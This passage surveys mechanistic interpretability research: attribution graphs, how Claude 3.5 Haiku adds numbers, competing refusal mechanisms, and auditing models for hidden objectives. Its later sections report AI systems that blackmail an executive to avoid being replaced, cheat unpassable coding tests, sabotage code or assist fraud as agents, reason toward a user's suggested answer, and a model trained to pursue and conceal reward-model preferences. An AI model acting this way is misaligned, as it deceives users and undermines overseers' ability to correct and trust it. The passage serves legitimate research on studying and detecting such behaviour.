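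If these counts are roughly right, the individual parts of a model may become clearer as models grow, while the full explanation gets longer. At 20 words per neuron, describing the neurons that the smallest Gemma model needs for one token would take 280,000 words. For the largest, it would take 5.7 million words, and the next token would need a somewhat different set of neurons.

This is a serious problem for complete reverse engineering but much less so for explaining one behaviour. The circuit for verb agreement had only about 100 neurons because it had to explain one choice, not everything that goes into predicting a token. Choosing neurons by their effect on the output instead of their activity might also reduce the number needed.

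Cammarata thinks larger models can be easier to interpret. Their neurons are narrower and so easier to recognise, and each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing, as in a crossword. The falling shares in the forum post fit the claim about narrower neurons. AI agents could also write millions of neuron descriptions, more than any person would have time to read.

The descriptions would still not explain how the neurons work together. There are about 98 million pairs among 14,000 neurons, and about 41 billion among 286,000. Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but researchers would have to find the ones that do. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active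 together with a neuron for socks. Accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also argues that the behaviour that most needs explaining may occur only on inputs unlike those researchers have tested.

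## Tracing a computation through a large model

To see how neurons or features combine to produce an answer, researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Much recent work follows the method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They developed it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's small commercial model. Each step of the method makes the computation easier to read but discards part of it.

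### A substitute for the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder doesn't show how the next layer turns activations into new ones, because the MLP's nonlinear function lies in between. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output as a sum of a few features, so its features can take the place of the layer's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

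aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ.

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ holds the feature activations, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. Training sets the matrices E and D by balancing prediction error against sparsity, much as in a sparse autoencoder.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. The compute needed to train a transcoder rises quickly with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

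The cross-layer transcoder misses some of what the MLP layers do. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. It can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is much easier to read, but it no longer shows the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, as the separate transcoders did.

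Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model. On text where the research model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, the replacement model made the same top prediction half the time. This is a demanding test because errors build up from layer to layer, but a replacement model that differs this often can't explain the original's answers by itself.

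### From the substitute to a graph

The researchers therefore adjust the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the gap between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, along with every attention weight and layer-normalisation scaling factor. They then add the gaps back as fixed error terms and hold the attention weights and scaling factors constant. The adjusted model reproduces the original's output exactly, but the error terms supply whatever the features miss, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation.

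With these quantities fixed, direct influences become simple arithmetic:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature. It then contributes 3 to the input of "Texas". If a "state" feature adds 0.5 and an error term subtracts 0.2, the total input is 3.3. The "Texas" feature becomes active if that total is above its threshold.

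Error terms influence later features, but nobody can trace what caused the error terms. The model refused a scrambled request for malware, but the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, and most have to go. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers add up each node's influence on the output along every route. They first turn inputs into shares, ignoring signs, so "Dallas" supplies 3/3.7 of the input to "Texas", or 81%. If "Texas" supplies half of the input to a "say Austin" feature, "Dallas" supplies about 41% of it by this route. With A as the matrix of direct shares, the total over routes of every length is

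B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The default pruning settings remove about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the connections, and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The table shows the trade-off for one short prompt that asks for an acronym. The last column estimates how much of the important nodes' input comes from features that remain in the graph.

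| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Input explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 83% |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 58% |

A person then groups features that play the same role. Another acronym prompt ends with "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters here. Grouping relies on judgement and discards differences that could matter on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

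Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model. They weaken or reverse a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first.

These tests are less strict than they sound. The researchers again held attention fixed, which made a direct influence almost certain to appear. Only the effects two or more steps later are informative, and the predictions are weaker there. One layer after a change, the replacement and original models shifted in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Removing features often had too little effect, so the researchers had to reverse them instead. They also usually reported the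 range of layers where the intervention worked best.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition allows a direct comparison with the toy network. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see exactly which sums activated each feature. Haiku answered every sum correctly. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95. The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 92 is closer to 95 than to 85.

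The combination feature is necessary because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The toy network solved the same problem by multiplying sines and cosines, whereas Haiku has in effect memorised the single-digit addition table.

Interventions support the separation into two paths. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the details are less certain than the overall structure.

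The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, because volume 1 came out in 1960 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

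Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers suggest that models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to do sums separately. The graph is incomplete, so some carrying could happen elsewhere in the model, but Haiku's explanation is clearly a poor description of the steps the researchers could confirm.

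This account is still much weaker than the one for the toy network, where formulas could replace most of the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues also discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly as waves with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and proposed a version of the clock method. The two accounts overlap, since a number's last digit determines its position on a wave with period 10. But some of Haiku's important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the wave description.

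### Why one graph doesn't explain the model

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Attention is a major reason for the failures. The method holds attention weights fixed, so it records what information moved between words but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but leaves out how the model came to attend to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model picked B because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla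 analysed queries and keys directly and revealed more about how such a model finds the letter of the correct answer.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes the question is why a feature is inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and are suppressed by features for familiar people. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer about someone obscure, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't show them.

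Two prompts may involve different features even when the model gives the same output. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

The weights between features are the same for every prompt, so studying them is the obvious remedy, but interference makes them hard to interpret. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, which gives many pairs large weights by accident. Two features that are never active together can have a strong connection that never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the problem by emphasizing pairs that are often active together, but this underrates inhibition, since a feature that always switches another off is never active alongside it. The approach worked best when they considered only features that are active on two-digit sums. Most connections then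 made sense, but only because the researchers had returned to a set of inputs small enough to list in full.

Each graph explains only one token, so long answers take much more work to analyse. Lindsey and colleagues say that the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one or two hours. At that rate, analysing a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or five to ten years of full-time work. Long reasoning also makes the attention problem worse. If a model makes a decision at token 300 that affects token 9,000, the later graph may show only that information came from earlier words. Text returned by a search engine or other tool is likewise just an input to the later graph, and the model's reason for requesting it is in an earlier one.

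### Adding attention and removing the transcoder

One way to explain an attention weight is to split it into pairs of features. The query and key behind a head's score are each roughly a sum of features, so

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the current and earlier words, and wᵢⱼ depends on the head. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the pair to look for is "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The drawback is the number of pairs. With 235 active features at each word, there could be about 55,000 for one head and one pair of words, and several heads may share the work.

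Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic took up this approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), and Shu and colleagues proposed replacement models that also cover attention in *Bridging the Attention Gap* (2026).

Arora and colleagues, at the research group Transluce and at Stanford, removed the transcoder and built their verb-agreement circuits from the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They run the model unchanged and simplify only the backward pass, which calculates influence. As in Anthropic's method, they hold attention weights and normalisation factors constant. They also halve the credit where a neuron multiplies its gate value by its up value, because the gradient would otherwise count the product twice. If the values are 3 and 2, for example, each would be credited with the full product of 6.

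With this method, about 200 neurons could reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form while the other neurons stayed at their average values. Holding those 200 at their averages instead removed nearly all of the preference. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output vector to represent "neurons", and circuits built from it were about 100 times larger than those built from the neurons' activations.

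Neuron graphs have an advantage over transcoders because they need no extra training and have no error terms. Like transcoders, though, they don't explain attention, and it isn't clear that they are as easy to read. Ameisen and colleagues found cross-layer transcoders clearly more interpretable than neurons in their own tests, while Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on how small and accurate the circuits were.

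Outside researchers can now make graphs for open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that computes them for models with ready-made transcoders and lets users test them by intervening on the model. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have also published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

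### Automating the analysis

Grouping and labelling features takes most of a researcher's time, so several teams have used language models to do it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini the prompt, the three most likely next tokens and descriptions of the features in a graph, and the model sorted the features into named groups. Small graphs cost about 5 cents each, and graphs with around 585 features cost about 60 cents.

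The team tested this on 100 questions to Gemma 2 2B, such as one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 cases, GPT-5 mini produced a group of features for the intermediate step, which is Texas in this example. It missed the relevant features in two of the other cases, and in the third the pruned graph contained no such features. Switching these groups off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activation raised it.

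The 97% is encouraging, but the task was easier because GPT-5 mini knows that Dallas is in Texas and could work out from the prompt alone what to look for. A search without a known answer is closer to what researchers need. Patel and colleagues made 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and had another model pick the most interesting. They reviewed ten and found two worth presenting, but nobody checked how many of the other 990 were interesting. In one of the two, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and Gemma predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

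Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *ADAG*, a system that automates the whole process for neurons. For each neuron, it measures which words in the prompt drove the activation and which possible outputs the neuron promoted or suppressed. It groups neurons with similar results, and a language model describes each group. A second model then uses the description to predict the measurements. The table compares ADAG's descriptions with those of a human expert for eight groups of neurons that people chose from the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The scores are average correlations between predicted and measured values.

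| What the description covers | Human expert | ADAG |
|---|---|---|
| Words that drive the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs the group affects | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison somewhat favours the system, which could use the best of 20 attempts for each group. Interventions give firmer evidence. When the researchers switched off a group that ADAG had found and labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

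They also applied ADAG to a prompt that led Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the figure to 88%, though it also made more answers incoherent. This result is more useful than the Dallas one because nobody had published the circuit beforehand. The team repeated its main analyses on Qwen3 32B, which is still nearly 90 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

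Other systems let the language model gather more evidence before it decides. According to Patel and colleagues, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to new prompts that a language model writes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an AI agent separately investigates each attention head or MLP layer in a known circuit, and a language model then groups them by function.

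Extra evidence matters because example texts can be misleading. When Patel and colleagues tried their method on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. People make similar mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues, working from example texts alone, first took Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They were able to correct the label by checking it against all 10,000 sums, but such an exhaustive check is impossible for a feature that responds to, say, harmful requests.

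## When mechanisms for different objectives compete

A suspicious request can activate some mechanisms that push a model towards helping and others that push it towards refusing. Tracing only one of these mechanisms isn't enough to predict whether the model will help or refuse, because that depends on the combined effect of all of them.

### A narrow margin

Because the final residual stream is a sum, each part of the model makes its own contribution to the gap between the logits of two rival tokens, A and B:

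logit(A) − logit(B) = Σ (u_A − u_B) · rᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the vector that part i adds at the last position, and u_A and u_B are the output matrix's vectors for the two tokens. The formula again leaves out the final rescaling step. If the gap is M and no other token is plausible, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᴹ).

The numbers in this example are invented. The model is about to start its reply with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and positive contributions favour "Sure".

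| Part | Borderline request | Plainly harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that respond to a request for instructions | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| MLP layers that continue a polite conversation | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Heads that respond to harmful subjects | −3.8 | −6.8 |
| Heads that read the operator's instructions | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| One minor head | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| Probability of "Sure" | 45% | 4% |
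| Probability of "Sure" without the minor head | 57% | 6% |

In the borderline case, the contributions almost cancel, so removing the minor head changes the more likely reply from "Sorry" to "Sure", but removing the same head has little effect with the harmful request. An ablation therefore measures a component's effect under one particular balance of contributions. A researcher who tested only the borderline request might wrongly conclude that this head controls whether the model refuses.

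Recording the gap is safer than recording only the answer, because removing the head changes the gap by 0.5 in both cases. In real models, however, a head's contribution varies with the prompt, and later parts of the model may compensate when the head is removed, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

### Known facts and false statements

One of the simplest conflicts is between a fact a model has learned and a false statement in its prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the fact gives "Apple", while copying from the prompt gives "Google". The model favored the copied answer 96% of the time.

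To see where this happened, they multiplied the residual stream by the output matrix after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. The gap between the two words' scores was close to zero in the first five layers and then grew, mainly because of the attention heads. A few heads did most of the copying. Two others accounted for about 70% of the contributions favouring the fact.

Those two heads attended to the false company name and lowered its logit, rather than retrieving the name of the right company. They are also the two negative name movers from the indirect-object circuit, where they lower the logit of the correct name, so they help the right answer in one task and hurt it in the other. They are much better described as suppressing words the model is about to repeat than as favouring the truth.

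When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the false name by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. The team had tried four multipliers and kept the one that worked best.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in both models in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, but found that the results depended heavily on the prompts. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the fact in 49.8% of cases without any intervention. Rewording the prompt had about the same effect as boosting the two heads, probably because the model could no longer just finish a repeated sentence.

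The results also depended on the subject of the prompt. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, and nearly all of these asked which company made a product. Names such as "Microsoft Office 2007" contain the answer. Boosting the two heads made factual answers more common than false ones in those two categories and in one about the internet and telecoms. In all the others, false answers remained more common.

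The intervention had much less effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the one head that strongly promoted the false word, or boosting the two that most promoted the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the newer model spreads this computation over more heads or whether their method missed the important ones.

### A ban on the right answer

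Instructions can also conflict. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2's chat model to answer truthfully in one word, but never to say a forbidden word. For the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", forbidding "California" causes a conflict, while forbidding "Florida" does not. They placed the ban in the system prompt, where an operator would put such a rule.

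The 7-billion-parameter model has 1,057 parts that write to the final sum: the initial embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers. The team replaced one part's contribution in a run where the forbidden word was harmless with its contribution from a run where "California" was forbidden. They recalculated the log-odds of the right answer, keeping the later parts' outputs fixed, and ranked the parts by the effect. Swapping the top 35 together suppressed the answer as strongly as the real ban did. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, this took 36 and 34 parts, respectively.

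The 35 parts had little in common, so the mechanism is less compact than it sounds. The most important head put 57% of its attention on the forbidden word, while another head put only 0.04% there. On average, the ban cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of more than 1,000, or about 6.9 in log-odds, which would be about 0.2 per part if spread evenly over the 35. Despite what they call a moderate amount of effort, the researchers could not fully explain what determines where even one suppressing head attends.

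The researchers found that one of these heads tended to attend to "California" even when that word was allowed. So they forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and added to the prompt that the assistant was "from California". The probability of the right answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely reply. This would not happen if the model simply followed the rule "don't say the forbidden word". Its apparent obedience comes at least partly from rough heuristics that usually have the same effect as the rule.

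### Defaults and delays in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In these experiments, competing mechanisms mostly add to or subtract from the logits of particular words. One mechanism can also switch off another before it affects the output, as when features for familiar names suppress Haiku's default "can't answer" features.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model. Features related to sport made it more likely to name one, but the "can't answer" features had a stronger effect, and Haiku output an apology. When they activated the features for known names and answers, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. With Michael Jordan, those features were active without intervention.

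The balance depends on whether the name is familiar, and Haiku can recognize a name without knowing the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he hadn't written. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. The graph suggests that the familiar name had partly switched off the mechanism for admitting ignorance, though from the outside the wrong answer might look as if an objective to be helpful had overridden an objective to be honest. This account is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required unusually strong interventions.

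In a second case, a request disguised its dangerous subject, and Haiku began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence. At first the features for harmful requests were barely active, so there was no real conflict. Haiku had produced the word for the dangerous object without combining it with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a feature for that combination early, Haiku could refuse immediately.

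Once the model had begun answering, the relevant features were active, but refusing would have meant stopping mid-sentence. At one early point, the probability of starting a refusal was about 5%. After the full stop, features for the start of a new sentence and features for harmful requests together promoted "However", which led into the refusal. Grammar and consistency with the text already written can therefore delay a refusal, even though no developer would list them as objectives that compete with safety.

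The graph misses an important part of this because it doesn't explain attention. Setting the new-sentence features to zero while holding attention fixed usually made Haiku refuse directly, without "However". When attention could change, the same intervention made it keep complying.

Honesty can also conflict with approval. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. When the user suggested an answer, Haiku produced reasoning steps that led to it. This fits an internal objective of pleasing the user, but it also fits a habit from text prediction, because worked solutions in the training text usually reach the answer someone has already stated.

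### Harmfulness and refusal

A model may refuse a harmless request because it represents the request as harmful, or for some other reason. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Both positions can carry information about the whole request.

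Ordinary cases don't help, because models usually refuse what is harmful and accept what is harmless. The team therefore examined harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. They gave each activation h a score:

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless requests).

A positive score means h is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the end of the user's request, the score depended mostly on whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests scored positive even if the model accepted them. At the end of the formatting tokens, it depended instead on the model's decision, and harmless requests scored positive if the model refused them.

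This is only a correlation, so the researchers also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They extracted a harmfulness direction from one position and a refusal direction from the other. Steering along either can make a model refuse, so they needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They took harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to which the model normally replies "No". Steering towards harmfulness tended to produce an affirmative reply such as "Certainly", while steering towards refusal still produced "No".

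That is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It also changes how to describe a needless refusal. If the activations at the end of the request already resemble those for harmless requests, then something other than a trade-off between serious harm and helpfulness triggered the refusal, perhaps a word like "kill".

Neither harmfulness nor refusal is necessarily represented by a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between types of harm than the refusal direction did. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen loosely grouped features that consistently influenced refusals across 200 harmful prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, fed into more general features for harmful requests. A dictionary trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Haiku may therefore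 have learned about many kinds of harm during pretraining, and later training may have connected them to refusal.

### Desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some representations seem to affect many conflicts without belonging to either side. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 words for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion, and averaged its activations over the stories. The vector for an emotion is

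v(emotion) = average over its stories − average over all emotions.

They then removed directions that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. In one check, they changed only the dose stated in a message about taking a painkiller. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, enough that the model would choose it about 77% of the time over an activity it had previously liked equally. Steering with "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

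Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes the more serious test, which involved blackmail. The model handles email at a fictional company and learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely uses blackmail.

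The results were similar for programming tasks whose tests the model could not pass honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered a solution that would pass the tests without doing what the user needed. Steering with "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, sometimes with no sign of emotion in the written reasoning, while steering with "calm" reduced it. These opposite effects make it unlikely that steering had merely damaged the model.

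The emotion vectors are better described as shifting the balance between possible actions, as changing several rows of the invented table at once would, than as objectives such as desperation or staying in service. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or next few words. While the model writes a story, they represent the character's emotions. They don't by themselves track the assistant's state over a conversation, although the model can look back at earlier positions through attention.

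### From two directions to two goals

An internal objective has to work across many situations, so finding two representations with opposing effects is only weak evidence that a model has one. At least three different arrangements could lead a model to usually put safety before helpfulness.

The weights might contain something that works like a ranking of objectives. If so, one mechanism should settle many different conflicts, and reversing it should reverse all their outcomes. None of the experiments above found such a mechanism.

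The model might instead determine the priority from each prompt. This fits the results on facts better, since turning a sentence into a question was enough to change which answer the model usually gave. It also fits the finding in *Forbidden Facts* that the suppressing heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, so they were responding to more than the ban.

Or the priority might exist only in how the observer describes the model. The two GPT-2 heads seemed to support the truth because the researchers had chosen prompts in which the repeated word was false. If the prompts had repeated a true statement, the same heads would probably have seemed to oppose the truth.

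One way to test whether a model has an objective is to block its usual route to a result and see whether it takes another. If the model in the blackmail scenario has an objective of avoiding replacement, then removing the affair from the emails should make it more likely to try other ways of avoiding replacement, such as arguing against the decision or delaying it. The same internal representation should affect all of these behaviors. One of Anthropic's results counts against the idea that the emotion vectors represent such an objective. Moderate steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which gave up its only leverage.

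Researchers also need to distinguish what causes a choice from what accompanies it. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study on the forum LessWrong, examined Google's Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of runs on the same prompt. One direction in the activations predicted whether the model would choose blackmail, but standard steering along it did not control the choice. Steering along a nearby direction for "desperate versus calm" did control it. Someone who found only the first direction might have called it the model's intention to blackmail, although changing it had little effect.

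Explanations based on behaviour alone leave even more room for error. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes recent models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents in experiments. A model might assist fraud for different reasons, which would need different remedies. It might put obedience before honesty, or it might fail to recognise the fraud, much as Haiku at first failed to connect a dangerous object with a request for instructions.

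### A toy network with two objectives

These questions could not arise for the modular-addition network, because each sum has only one correct answer. Memorisation and the rotation method competed during training, but whenever they gave different answers, at least one was wrong. When helping conflicts with refusing, however, both mechanisms may be working exactly as training shaped them.

The small networks described earlier each had only one task. *Forbidden Facts* put a simple conflict into a full-sized model, but the researchers had over a thousand parts to analyse and did not fully explain any suppressing head. Researchers could instead build a conflict into a toy network, for example by giving the modular-addition network a third number that it must not output. Training would reward the correct sum and penalise the forbidden number, and the size of the penalty would determine which objective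 should take priority when the two numbers are the same.

Such a network would have 113 × 113 × 113 = 1,442,897 possible inputs, still few enough for researchers to check them all. The two objectives would conflict on 12,769 of them. Researchers could train some networks with a fixed priority and others with a token that sets the priority for each problem, then test whether they can tell the two kinds apart using patching and ablation. With a chat model, nobody knows in advance whether the priority is fixed or depends on the input.

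## Searching for objectives a model does not disclose

In alignment auditing, researchers investigate whether a model has an undisclosed objective, which a developer wants to know before release. A single feature for an unexpected topic may be enough of a lead, because an auditor can then question the model about that topic and see whether its outputs confirm the suspicion. The auditor doesn't need a full account of how the model settles conflicts between objectives.

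Nobody has a list of a real model's flaws, so it is hard to tell how much an audit has missed. Researchers therefore test their methods in auditing games. One team trains a model organism, a model with a deliberate flaw, and people or AI agents who don't know the flaw try to find it.

### A model that pleases its graders

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model organism was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to give answers that reward models rate highly. Reward models are networks that score answers in place of human judges during preference training, and like human judges, they can have odd preferences.

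*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained in two stages. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

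Training never rewarded the model for acting on the five preferences left out of the second stage, so if it acts on those too, it has learned more than 47 separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and found that it did act on preferences it had only read about. This comes close to an internal objective, since one tendency steers the outputs in situations as different as recipes and medical advice. Concealment is part of the same objective because, according to the invented paper, reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

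*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model and three found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented paper. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed information about reward-model biases. When they had it complete a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. Neither method worked on the Llama version after it was trained in concealment.

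It is less clear how much sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added. Marks and colleagues had trained theirs on text that included the invented documents. Automated auditors later succeeded with an SAE trained this way but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an SAE trained on the invented documents is essentially a complicated way of searching the training data.

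The Llama replication offers some evidence to the contrary. Its SAE was not trained on the documents, yet one feature was active both on the documents about the Oxford paper and when the model quoted needless population figures, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which were on the invented list. But the researchers found the feature by adding up activations over prompts from the model's own training set, and they already knew which habits to look for. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so its usual description would hardly have alerted an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether it would have helped a team in the game.

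### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an Anthropic agent that questions the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. A single agent won the Marks game 13% of the time, and a common failing was fixating on an early hypothesis. When an outer program pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. With a 13% chance of success on each attempt, just four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling lost some correct findings. The researchers had also developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on a new one.

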